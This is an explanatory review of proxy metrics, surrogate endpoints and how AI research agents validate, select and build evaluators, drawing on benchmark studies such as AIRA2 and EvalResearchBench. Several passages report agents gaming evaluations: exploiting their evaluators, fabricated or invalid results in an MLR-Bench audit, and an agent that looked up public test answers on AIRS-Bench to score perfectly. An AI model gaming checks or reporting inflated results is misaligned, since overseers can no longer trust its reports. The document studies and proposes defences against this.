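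Researchers often have no reference scores when they choose a proxy, but they can observe the outcome itself later. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a case from US healthcare that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed. Models select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs, and many of them used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared one model's predictions with the patients' actual health, which the model did not use. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy, because cost depends on access to care as well as on need. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black.

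A hidden test that scored predictions against costs would not have revealed this problem, because the model could predict new patients' costs accurately and still choose the wrong people. This is why Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from accuracy on held-out data.

Clinical trials have a formal version of this check. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome like stroke or death. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is good if a test for an effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the outcome. In practice, researchers look for four things:

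1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the last condition is P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). It means that the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogate.

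The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that improving a proxy does not always improve the outcome it predicts. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, such as encainide and flecainide. The trial randomly assigned patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the beats to continue taking it or to take a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs also harmed the heart in a way that counting extra beats did not detect.

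Checking Prentice's conditions requires a trial that measures the real outcome, and after that trial nobody needs a surrogate for that treatment. The surrogate is useful only for later treatments, which may work differently. The fourth condition is also hard to establish, because a small trial can easily miss a treatment effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. Stronger evidence comes from comparing effects on the surrogate with effects on the outcome across many trials of different treatments.

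Companies that run many online experiments are well placed to test proxies against past results. Suppose a news team cares about whether readers still subscribe after six months and wants a proxy it can measure in the first week, such as the number of articles opened. For each past experiment, it computes the effect of the tested change on each candidate proxy and on subscriptions six months later. It then picks the proxy whose changes best predicted the changes in subscriptions.

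The team has to test the metric by comparing experiments, because comparing readers would mislead it. Readers who open more articles probably stay longer, because they like news. But an experiment with alarming headlines could raise the number of articles opened while driving readers away.

Chance can also make a useless proxy look good. If the group that received a new version happened to include more keen readers, both the proxy and subscriptions would look higher even if the change did nothing. Across many small experiments, this alone produces a correlation. The team can avoid this problem by randomly splitting the readers in each experiment into halves, then measuring the proxy on one half and subscriptions on the other. Even then, a good result shows only that the proxy works for the kinds of change the team has already tried.

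### Why optimising a proxy can break it

A proxy that passes all these checks can still fail once a system starts to search for high scores. Akhbari defines the proxy-quality gap for a single run τ, which takes a task x and produces a result y(τ), such as a trained model. With e for the proxy's score and q for the true quality, as before, and leaving out the step that combines several scores into one, the gap is

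Δ(τ) = |e(τ) − q(x, y(τ))|.

Some of the damage comes from selection alone, as with the best of the news team's twenty equal versions. In practice, versions also differ in quality. Suppose the proxy score is e = q + ε, where the true quality q and the error ε are independent and each varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then has a respectable 0.71 correlation with quality. If a system tries 10 versions and keeps the one with the highest e, that version will on average score 2.2 above the mean, but its quality will be only 1.1 above. With 100 versions, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. The larger search overstates quality by more, 1.8 instead of 1.1, but it also finds a better version on average. Under these assumptions the search is worth doing, as long as the winning score isn't taken as the version's true quality.

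A hidden test corrects the winning score if the error ε comes from a small validation split, but not if it comes from the metric itself. Akhbari cites agents that found shortcuts in their data, such as giving the most frequent answer to a set of maths problems. Solutions that used these shortcuts also scored well on the held-out data, because the shortcuts worked there too.

The more serious failure happens when the search reaches versions unlike those on which the proxy was checked. This happened to the news team when its model learned to copy from the article. Suppose a summariser has real skill s and copies a share c of its text. Copying lowers its quality, q = s − c, but raises the judge's score, e = s + c. If all the early versions copy between 5% and 10%, nearly all the differences in e come from s, and the judge agrees almost perfectly with readers. If the search then reaches a version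 that raises c from 0.1 to 0.9, this adds 0.8 to e and takes 0.8 off q. The earlier check was sound for the versions it covered, but c barely varied among them.

The heart drugs failed for the same reason. The number of extra heartbeats predicted death when it varied naturally, but the drugs that changed it also affected survival in other ways. Prentice's fourth condition applies directly here if the "treatment" is any change an agent makes to a model. A proxy is safe for changes that affect quality only through what the proxy measures. People validate a proxy with certain changes in mind, and a capable agent may make changes they didn't consider.

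It is less clear how fast the gap grows in real research systems. Akhbari writes only that it may widen with deeper search, and cites as support cases of agents exploiting their evaluators. In one case, an audit of ten MLR-Bench tasks found fabricated or invalid results in eight. These cases show that poor work can score highly, but they do not compare short searches with long ones.

A team can still guard against the problem by collecting new human labels for the versions the search favours, since the labels from the start of the project describe earlier versions. It can also keep a second, more expensive measure that the agent can't access. Akhbari describes building the audit into the search, so that the evaluator improves while the agent works. That catches exploits earlier, but an agent that sees the audit's results and uses them to choose between versions is optimising for the audit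 too.

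## How well do agents validate their own models when the test score is hidden?

Even with a sound metric, an agent may not know how well its work scores. In MLE-bench, the agent has the metric but not the test labels, so it estimates each version's score on data it held back and usually submits the version with the highest estimate. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a simple case, in which the system holds back a random 20% of the training data, scores each program on it, and sends the highest-scoring program to the hidden test.

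Oracle selection means grading every version an agent produced on the hidden test and taking the best one. No agent can do this in real work, but it shows how good the agent's best version was. The selection gap is the difference between that version's score and the score of the version the agent chose. An agent that produces only one version has a gap of zero however badly it validates, so a small gap suggests good validation only if the agent had several different versions to choose from.

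### Two ways to choose the wrong version

Suppose an agent has to predict whether a user of a music service will skip the next song, and the hidden test contains only users who don't appear in the training data. For version X, the agent splits its data at random, so most users have songs in both the training and validation sets. The model can recognise these users, and it scores 0.90 on validation. The agent later splits the data by user, and version Y scores 0.86.

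| Version | How the agent split its data | Validation score | Hidden-test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | At random | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Y | By user | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The agent submits X, which scores 0.80 on the hidden test, although Y would have scored 0.85, so its selection gap is 0.05. X's validation score was 0.10 too high. If Y's had been too high by the same amount, the agent would have compared 0.90 with 0.95 and picked Y. It chose wrongly because it compared scores from two different splits.

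Even if the agent used the random split for both versions, it could still choose the wrong one. A model that memorises each user's taste gains more from the leak than one that learns general patterns, so X could still score higher. The agent needs to test every version on the same split, and that split has to resemble the hidden test. *Agent Laboratory* uses a fixed 20% for every version, but because that 20% is random, it would not resemble the hidden test on this task.

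Suppose the agent has a good validation split and uses it every time. One version of its model gets 85% of 1,000 validation examples right, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/1000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Another version gets 86%. If the agent measured the two on separate samples of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points, and two equally good versions would differ in score by a point or more about half the time.

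Testing both versions on the same 1,000 examples makes the comparison more precise, because they will make many of the same mistakes. Suppose only the new version is right on 35 examples and only the old version is right on 25. The new version then scores one point higher, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the gain is still weak evidence. For a one-point gain to equal two standard errors, the agent would need about 2,400 shared examples, or about 10,000 in each of two separate samples. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the winner's score, as with the news team's twenty equal versions.

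### What agents lose by choosing for themselves

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo et al., 2025) compared ways for an agent to search through versions of a program, varying the rule for choosing which version to work on next and the steps (operators) that turn one version into another. The best combination raised the medal rate on the easier part of MLE-bench from 39.6% to 47.7%.

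*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score (oracle selection) raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had already built the versions that won these extra medals but had not chosen them. This gain seems to be at least as large as the gain from the best redesign of the search, though the two may not come from exactly the same runs.

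Medal rates are a crude measure of this loss. A medal has a threshold, so an agent may climb from the 5th to the 55th percentile of the human leaderboard on a hard competition without winning one. An agent's percentile is roughly the share of human entries it beats. In *MLE-World* (2026), the AIDE harness won gold twice as often as a rival called Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%), but Fusion submitted a valid solution more often and averaged 10.4 percentile points higher. The two larger studies from 2026 therefore report percentiles alongside medals.

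### Taking validation away from the agent

Hambardzumyan and colleagues name two causes of the gap. Agents report their own scores and may game them. Systems also use the same validation data to guide the search and to make the final choice, so a longer search overfits more. They add that ordinary mistakes corrupt the scores.

In one competition, an agent had to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. Its code stored the true outcomes as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches, so it returned 0.0, a perfect score on that metric, regardless of the model's predictions. A search that selects by self-reported scores would keep this version as its best for the rest of the run.

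Their remedy is a protocol called Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. Before the search starts, the harness splits the labelled data once, at random. The agent gets 80% for training. A search set and a selection set get 10% each.
2. When the agent hands in a version, the harness computes its score on the search set, on a separate copy of the computing environment. The agent sees the score but never the labels.
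3. When the search ends, the harness picks the final version by its score on the selection set, which played no part in the search.

The experiment covered 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs of each, and used eight GPUs and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. In a comparison version of the same system, agents made their own data splits and reported their own scores. The table shows the average percentile.

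| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents validate their own models | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate the effect at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the differences in the table. By either set of figures, the agents that validated their own models did no better with two more days of computing.

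These figures are larger than the selection gap alone, because better scores also improve the search, which builds each new version from earlier high-scoring ones. Even under the protocol, the submitted version was still about 4 points below the oracle's choice after 24 hours.

The protocol fixes the split, hides the labels and removes the agent's control over the scoring code together, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues did test the effect of the selection set separately. Choosing the final version on the search set, which the agent had been optimising against, gave almost the same result as choosing it on the untouched selection set. If agents had been overfitting the search set, the versions chosen on it should have got worse with time, but they didn't. They conclude that the decline in earlier studies came from inconsistent evaluation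 rather than from overfitting, which undercuts the second of their two causes. They allow that overfitting may become a problem when agents have more computing power. Human submissions sometimes overfit Kaggle's public leaderboards, which is why Chan and colleagues grade agents against the private ones.

The protocol also has two limits. A person has to prepare the splits for each task, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that agents could learn to do this. And hidden labels don't help when the answers are public. When they ran the system on AIRS-Bench, it beat the best recorded result on 11 of 20 tasks, but they audited the code and found problems in 5 of the 11. On a task with questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the dataset's public repository, built a table that matched test questions to their answers, and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the published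 result. No validation split would have exposed this, because the score on the hidden test was just as high.

### One long session or many short attempts

The *AIRA2* result shows what agents gain when someone else does the validation. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, measured how much the gap depends on the way an agent organises its own work. They gave GLM 5.2, a model with public weights, 24 hours and one GPU on each of 29 MLE-bench competitions. They ran two main kinds of agent:

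- In the first, the model makes many separate attempts of up to six hours. Each attempt ends with one set of predictions and a validation score that the agent measured itself. At the end, the harness submits the attempt with the highest reported score.
- In the second, which they call Malena, the model works in one continuous session for the whole 24 hours. It registers as many submissions as it likes, each with its own validation score, and the one with the highest score counts.

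They also tested three kinds of agent in between, where each new attempt starts from an earlier one. "Chain" always continues from the latest attempt, and "greedy" continues from the one with the best validation score. UCB1 favors both attempts with high scores and attempts the search has rarely revisited. The figures are average percentiles, and the last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap.

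| Agent | Submitted version | Best version | Selection gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 to 9.6 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 to 5.4 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 to 5.1 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

The best versions from independent attempts and from the single session scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. The single session's final score was still about 5 points higher, almost entirely because of better choices among its versions. A benchmark that reported only final scores would make the single session look like the better model builder. The choices in "Chain" were nearly as good as the single session's, but the versions to choose from were weaker.

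The intervals come from resampling the runs on a fixed set of competitions, so they reflect chance differences between runs and don't show how the gap would change on other competitions. These experiments also used the original competition files, which included test answers in three of the competitions. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired these files for a later comparison, where the single session's gap was 1.8 points, so the leaks probably didn't cause its small gap. They don't report the gap for independent attempts on the repaired files.

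Running several agents in parallel widened the gap between the versions they submitted and their best versions. On 14 competitions of intermediate difficulty, one session's submitted versions averaged 66.5 and its best versions 69.3, a gap of 2.8. With three sessions side by side on the same machine, the submitted versions averaged 67.8 and the best 71.8, a gap of 4.0. When the three sessions could also send each other messages, the submitted versions averaged 58.9 and the best 68.6, a gap of 9.7.

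A shorter 12-hour experiment had similar results for parallel work. Running three sessions instead of one raised the best version's score by about 7 points and the submitted version's by about 1, so the gap between them grew from 4.3 to 10.6 points. But in this experiment, messages between sessions narrowed the gap to 7.1, so their effect on selection is unclear. The intervals on most of these averages are 5 to 10 points wide. The more consistent finding is that extra agents produce better versions that the system then fails to pick.

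### Attempts to narrow the gap

In an appendix, Brilliantov and colleagues tested three ways of helping independent attempts choose better, using 12-hour runs on the same 29 competitions.

| Change | Submitted version | Best version | Selection gap | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 to 7.4 |
| Strict validation rules in the instructions | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 to 7.3 |
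| A shared baseline program and split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A fixed validation set with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 to 5.9 |

The rules told the agent how to avoid leakage. For the shared baseline, a first attempt built a simple program with a careful validation split, and every later attempt started from that workspace. In the last change, which resembles the protocol in *AIRA2*, the harness made one split with MLE-bench's own data scripts and hid the labels from the agent. Brilliantov and colleagues treat this change as an upper limit on what such splits can achieve, because nobody would have those scripts outside a benchmark.

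None of the changes clearly improved the submitted version. The shared baseline had by far the smallest gap, but mostly because its best versions were almost 5 points worse. Brilliantov and colleagues say they had too few runs to draw strong conclusions.

They suggest that the size of the gap depends on whether the validation scores are comparable. In independent attempts, agents design a new split each time, so the harness ranks scores that aren't on a common scale, as with X and Y above. A single session reuses one split, and the shared baseline supplies a common split. They call this only a hypothesis because they didn't test its main prediction, that the gap should be wider in a pool of versions that agents validated in many different ways than in an equally large pool validated in one way.

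The results with the fixed validation set don't fit this hypothesis well. The set put every attempt on the same scale, so the gap should have shrunk about as much as it did with the shared baseline, but it shrank by about one point, and the intervals overlap heavily. The shared baseline results also have another possible explanation. Attempts that start from the same program probably resemble one another, so choosing the wrong version lowers the score only a little. That would account for both the smaller gap and the weaker best version. It doesn't explain the single-session results as easily, since the best versions from a single session were as good as those from independent attempts. An experiment could separate the two explanations by rescoring a fixed pool of finished versions on one split and checking whether the choice improves.

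A fixed hidden validation set improved results by 13 points or more in *AIRA2* but made no measurable difference here, most likely because the systems use the scores differently. *AIRA2* uses them to guide a search of up to 72 hours, while independent attempts use them only once, to make the final choice. But the studies also differ in model, running time and hardware, so this comparison can't settle why the results differ.

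### Do stronger models or simpler harnesses help?

Brilliantov and colleagues also compared their single session with existing harnesses on 30 competitions, using the repaired files. One of these harnesses, MLEvolve, works much like the systems of 2025. It keeps a tree of programs, asks the model for a new one at each step, and submits the one with the best validation score, which a language model reads from the program's printed output. The table shows how many percentage points oracle selection would have added to the medal rate, with models ordered from weakest to strongest by their single-session results.

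| Model | MLEvolve | One continuous session |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 10.8 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.3 | 5.6 |

The loss with MLEvolve is about the same as the 9 to 13 points that Toledo et al. found, and it doesn't shrink as the models improve. The single session's loss doesn't shrink steadily either. Across the same four models, the average percentile of the version it submitted rose from 32 to 73, so stronger models build much better versions but don't seem to choose among them any better. All four models have public weights. The study didn't test the private models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

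The harness makes more difference to the gap, though its simplicity may not be the reason. Arbor and AiScientist are more elaborate harnesses, and they also had small gaps, of 0.3 to 3.3 percentile points. In AiScientist, the agent must compare its candidates against its own experiment log before it submits. In one case it chose a combination of two models, which scored 0.944, over the individual models, which scored 0.942 and 0.938. A difference of 0.002 is probably within the noise unless the validation set was very large, but the scores were at least comparable because they all came from one validation scheme that the agent had designed.

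An agent with a smaller gap can still submit worse programs. With GLM 5.2, AiScientist's gap was 1.0 point and the single session's was 1.8, but AiScientist's submissions averaged 61.4 and the single session's averaged 69.7. With Gemma, the weakest model, MLEvolve's gap in percentile points was more than twice the single session's, but it still submitted better versions because its search found much better programs than Gemma found alone.

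Published scores can hide the gap between the version an agent submits and its best version. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its system earned a medal on 54 of the 75 MLE-bench competitions in at least one of three runs, though it labels this figure as descriptive and also gives a separate medal rate for each run. The paper measures costs up to the first version that earned a medal, but the agent would not know to stop there because it can't see the medal thresholds or its test score. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran the same system with GLM 5.2, its submitted versions won medals in 24.4% of runs and its best versions in 40.0%.

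NatureBench, a benchmark of tasks from papers in the *Nature* family of journals, lets the agent query the grader as often as it likes and, like FML-bench, counts the best score from any point in the run. In the EPFL and Apple tests, the single session made a median of 16 queries per run and MLEvolve made 8. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that making fewer queries may put MLEvolve at a disadvantage regardless of the quality of its ideas.

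## How good are the evaluators that agents build from scratch?

The agents in these experiments chose among their own models, but people had already chosen the metric. In other recent experiments, agents had to build the whole evaluator, which consists of the questions, the grading rules and the weights that combine the grades into a score.

Attempts to automate benchmark construction go back to at least 2024. *AutoBencher* (2024) searches subjects such as history and economics for important topics on which models answer questions inaccurately. *BenchAgents* (2024) divides the job among four agents, which plan the benchmark, write the test items, check them and score the answers, while a developer gives feedback. Construction has since become cheap. In *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), agents built 198 of the 200 software-engineering test cases requested, at an average cost of $0.79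 and in an average of 36 minutes each. Nearly all of them run, but Bouzenia and Pradel warn that someone still has to check their validity.

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the quality of questions written by six models in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, using a panel of ten models. Between 3.5% and 14.1% of each model's questions failed the filters, for example because they were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. Among the questions that passed, those from models with more failures tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). Skill at answering questions was only loosely correlated with skill at writing them (0.37). Both correlations are based on a handful of models, so either could be due to chance.

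An evaluator with good questions may still rank models in the wrong order. Checking this requires comparing the finished evaluator with a standard.

### How EvalResearchBench works

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in EvalResearchBench, published in October 2026. An agent, called the researcher, has to build a cheap evaluator that reproduces the results of expensive benchmarks, called the targets. The evaluator measures a set of models, called the candidates, and the targets' published scores for those models serve as the right answers.

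Six of the fourteen targets test coding, five test "co-work" (professional tasks such as gathering information and writing documents) and three test reasoning. The evaluator gives each candidate one score in each of these three domains, and Zhang and colleagues compare that score with every target in the domain.

The researcher can see reference scores for six of the fourteen targets and can run its draft questions on four of the thirteen candidates. The other eight targets and nine candidates stay sealed until it has finished. The sealed candidates are used to test whether the evaluator works on models the researcher didn't tune it on, and the sealed targets to test whether it captures, for example, coding ability in general or only the three coding benchmarks whose scores the researcher saw.

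The researcher has three hours, $100 for its own thinking, and $100 for pilot tests. The pilot budget pays for answers from the visible candidates and for any helper models, such as a judge. The budgets are separate so that long deliberation can't use up the money for testing. The researcher also gets descriptions of the targets, some of their original tasks, and records of earlier runs. It can reuse tasks, write new ones, repair graders, and set the weights and the maximum answer length.

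At the end, the researcher submits a program with at least 100 questions and can't change it afterward. Zhang and colleagues then run the program on all thirteen candidates, spending at most $120 in total and $30 on any one candidate. They don't send the results back, so the researcher can't revise its evaluator to fit them.

For comparison, the researchers built a simple evaluator called Random120. They picked sixteen public sources of questions, such as the programming exercises in HumanEval and the exam questions in MMLU, and decided how many to take from each. A program then drew 40 questions per domain at random, and every question counted equally. They did not consult the reference scores. Although the questions were drawn at random, the choice of sources and the number taken from each reflect a fair amount of human judgement about what a broad test should cover.

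### How close the evaluators came

Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and three Chinese developers each acted as the researcher once. The table gives the results for the eight evaluators that finished. Pairwise agreement measures how well an evaluator orders the models, and Score also measures level. An evaluator that can't tell any models apart gets 50% pairwise agreement and a Score of 0.

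| Evaluator | Score, visible targets | Score, sealed targets | Score, all | Agreement, visible targets | Agreement, sealed targets | Agreement, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 24.2 | 22.8 | 67.0% | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17.8 | 26.1 | 22.6 | 76.5% | 73.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.4 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 67.3% | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.9 | 24.7 | 21.8 | 62.0% | 67.1% | 64.9% |
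| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 19.1 | 18.0 | 70.4% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.1 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 62.5% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 14.3 | 62.9% | 66.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.8 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 62.2% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| Random120 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 66.9% | 69.3% | 68.3% |

No evaluator could reach 100% agreement, because targets in the same domain sometimes rank the same two models differently. Zhang and colleagues used the reference scores to find the ordering of models that best fits the targets, and even that ordering agrees with only 91.2% of the pairs. Grok's evaluator closed about 60% of the gap between a coin flip and this maximum, and Random120 closed about 44%.

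Random120 has results for only twelve candidates, so Zhang and colleagues also recomputed every evaluator on those twelve. Seven of the eight evaluators beat Random120 on Score, but only four beat it on pairwise agreement, and two of those, Astra and Fable 5.1, led by less than a percentage point. So only Grok and Kimi K3 were clearly better than Random120's careful random draw at ranking models.

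The agents did worst in coding. Random120 matched the coding targets' ordering on 75% of pairs, more than any agent's evaluator. Opus 5's evaluator matched it on 54% and Astra's on 58%. In co-work, Random120 matched the targets on only 60% of pairs, while Kimi K3's evaluator matched them on 82%.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) also found that random selection did well. It tested fourteen ways of picking a fifth of the tasks in ten agent benchmarks to estimate an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark. A method that spread its picks across categories of task was the best on five of the ten. Plain random sampling was significantly more accurate than all six methods that picked tasks by their estimated difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, random sampling had a median error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 for a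 method that relied on a language model's ratings of several kinds of difficulty. Estimating a success rate is a different task from ranking models, but Random120 combines the two approaches that did well, coverage and random selection.

Fable 5.1 had the highest Score on the visible targets and Grok on the sealed ones. For pairwise agreement, Grok led on the visible targets and Kimi K3 on the sealed ones. Most evaluators did better on the sealed targets, probably because those are easier to match. Even Random120, which nobody fitted to any reference scores, improved from 9.3 to 16.0, so the gains don't show that the other evaluators avoided overfitting. Fable 5.1's Score fell from 23.4 to 20.9, as one would expect if it had fitted the visible benchmarks too closely.

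The Scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 100, partly because some of the targets are incompatible. Six of the candidates have reference scores on both ProgramBench and SWE-bench Multilingual, two of the coding targets, and they average 0.75% on the first and 87.6% on the second. An evaluator that returns one coding score per model can't be close to both. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate the highest possible Score, but they repeated the comparison on eight targets with more similar scales. The best Score there was 33.5, for Fable 5.1, so most of the shortfall remains even when the targets are compatible.

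The order at the top of the table also means little. The four highest Scores are within a point of one another. When Zhang and colleagues rescored three of the evaluators on random subsets of 60 of their questions, the standard deviation of the Score was between 2.2 and 3.7 points. Scores from the full evaluators, which have 100 or more questions, vary less, but probably still too much to resolve a gap of one point. The order also depends on the method of averaging. On the twelve shared candidates, Grok has the highest Score if every target counts equally, but Astra leads and Grok is fifth if every domain does.

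### What went wrong

Truncated answers caused trouble for several researchers. A reasoning model can reach its output limit before it writes an answer, and the empty answer still counts towards its score. In one of Opus 5's pilots, 36 of 102 answers hit the limit and 32 of those were empty, so Opus raised its limits before submitting. In Astra's final evaluator, twelve candidates gave 96 answers to the eight spreadsheet tasks, and 46 of those stopped at the limit without a final answer.

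Those eight tasks were nevertheless among Astra's most useful. Without them, its co-work Score falls by 32 points and its co-work pairwise agreement by 13. The candidates that finished within the limit were probably also the ones that did well on the targets. But this signal depends on the limit, and a developer who used the evaluator to improve a model might raise the model's score just by making it write less.

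The evaluator from Claude Fable 5, the ninth researcher, reached its $120 limit after producing only 20 of the 39 required scores (thirteen candidates in three domains). It had 118 questions with long answers, and two candidates, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accounted for $52 of the cost. GPT-5.5 was one of the visible candidates, so the researcher could have found out during its pilots how expensive that model was to test.

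Grok's evaluator had the highest pairwise agreement and was also the cheapest of those for which Zhang and colleagues recorded a cost, at $8.63 to run on all the candidates. Fable 5.1's had almost the same number of questions and cost $109. Grok first tried hard questions, but the answers were cut off at the length limit, so it switched to short questions that a program could check without a model as judge.

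DeepSeek V4 Pro also tried to write questions that a program could grade, but many were too easy to separate the candidates. One question about counting letters included the answer in its instructions, and another about converting a time gave the converted time. Questions like these test whether a model can copy a string into the right format, which nearly every current model can do. DeepSeek revised its coding tasks to make them harder, but the candidates' scores in coding and co-work still clustered near the top.

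The weights caused the most avoidable damage. Grok ran its draft questions on three of the visible candidates, grouped the questions by which candidates passed them, and had a program search for weights that reproduced the order of the reference scores and the gaps between them. In co-work, one of the visible targets gave these candidates similar scores. The search therefore put most of the weight on questions that all three had passed, and six of the twenty questions received 93.9% of the weight.

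With these weights, a model that passes the six heavy questions and fails the other fourteen scores 94 out of 100. With equal weights, it would score 30. GPT-5.5, Astra and Sol all scored 100% on Grok's co-work questions, but between 71% and 82% on Fable 5.1's evaluator.

Zhang and colleagues recalculated Grok's results with equal weights, using the same answers and grades. On the twelve shared candidates, its overall Score rose from 22.2 to 37.0, higher than the Score of any evaluator that a researcher submitted, and its co-work Score rose from 25.8 to 50.8. Pairwise agreement stayed at 76%. Grok's questions were useful, but fitting the weights to three models had lowered its scores.

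Pilot tests helped agents find mistakes in their own questions and grading rules. In one of Astra's pilots, a candidate's business memo scored 11 out of 12 because it left out an average closing time. Astra noticed that the question hadn't asked for it and added the request. It also loosened a grading rule that accepted only one design for a task with several reasonable ones. GLM corrected invalid examples and wrong numerical answers.

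Attempts to make the questions measure more were less successful. Kimi K3 added five hard coding problems because candidates were scoring near the maximum, which raised its Score but slightly lowered its pairwise agreement. Astra read the source material of the coding targets, decided that its questions neglected large codebases, and added eight tasks about tracing a program across several files, which did not change its pairwise agreement. Both additions were sensible, but the pilots had at most four candidates, too few to show how little the additions would contribute.

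### How much the results can show

Each researcher had only one attempt, so the results don't show how much the same model's evaluators would vary between runs. The GPT and Grok researchers used the Codex harness and the others used Claude Code, so each result reflects both the model and its harness.

Each target also has reference scores for only 7 to 12 candidates. Nine candidates form at most 36 pairs, and one misplaced model can affect eight of them. The candidates vary widely, from Gemma 4 31B, a small model with public weights, to GPT-6 Astra, so an evaluator that orders 75% of these pairs correctly may be close to useless for comparing two versions of the same model.

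The larger limitation is that evaluators are graded on how well they agree with existing benchmarks, including the benchmarks' mistakes, so an evaluator that avoided a benchmark's flaw could lose marks for it. EvalResearchBench also leaves out a large part of the original problem, which is deciding what to measure. Zhang and colleagues named the target benchmarks and provided scores for six of them, so the researcher only had to find a cheaper way to measure the same things.

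That job is hard even with more time and a single target, so that there are no conflicts between targets. In *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents had 16 hours to write about 50 questions that would rank models in the same order as Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and another 16 hours to do the same for SWE-bench Verified. They could test their questions on seven models, while three others stayed hidden. The best evaluators ordered 69% of model pairs correctly for Terminal-Bench and 62% for SWE-bench. Five of the ten evaluators scored below 50%, although Zhu and colleagues count a tie as a mistake, whereas Zhang and colleagues give it half a point.

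Some of the evaluators had clearly overfitted. DeepSeek V4 Pro's imitation of SWE-bench got 70% of the pairs right among the seven models that the agent could test, but only 3 of the 22 pairs that involved a hidden model. The 19 errors aren't independent, since misplacing three models is enough to get nearly all of these pairs wrong, but this is the failure that matters to someone with a new model to test. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its graders and reached 75% on the visible models. When Zhu and colleagues collected new answers from the same models, its submitted evaluator got 55%. GLM may have changed other things before submitting, so the weights may not explain the whole drop.

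### What general coding agents lack

In *EvalBuilder* and EvalResearchBench, agents had reference scores to aim for. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied a more open-ended request that developers often make. They gave a coding agent another agent's source code and records of its runs, and told it to write an evaluation. They did this for twenty agents, including a trip planner, a hotel search assistant and a system that processes medical documents.

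Most of the experiments used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. When Claude Code planned the evaluation before writing the code, it produced twelve metrics per agent on average and about 1,900 lines of code. Many of the metrics measured response times, word counts and the like, which are weak evidence of whether the agent did its job. Only 30% of the evaluations ran without errors and gave meaningful results on the first attempt. Some of the failed evaluations ran without errors but always returned zero, or tested made-up data instead of the agent's real output. Zhou and colleagues also counted an evaluation as a failure if it treated the agent's output as the correct answer, since it would then give the same score whatever the agent did.

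The coding agent's evaluation plans were often better than its code. For a careers assistant, the plan called for an expert to rate the answers from 1 to 5, but the code only checked whether certain keywords were present. For the trip planner, the code counted matches with a list of 30 verbs, so an itinerary could score as well for saying "the museum was closed" as for describing a visit. Depending on the agent's setup, between 35% and 75% of its evaluations used keyword counts like these.

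The model could describe a reasonable measure but then implemented something easier, which is a different weakness from poor programming. Planning without further guidance seems to have made the evaluations worse. With Sonnet, a language model judge usually preferred the evaluations Claude Code wrote without a plan.

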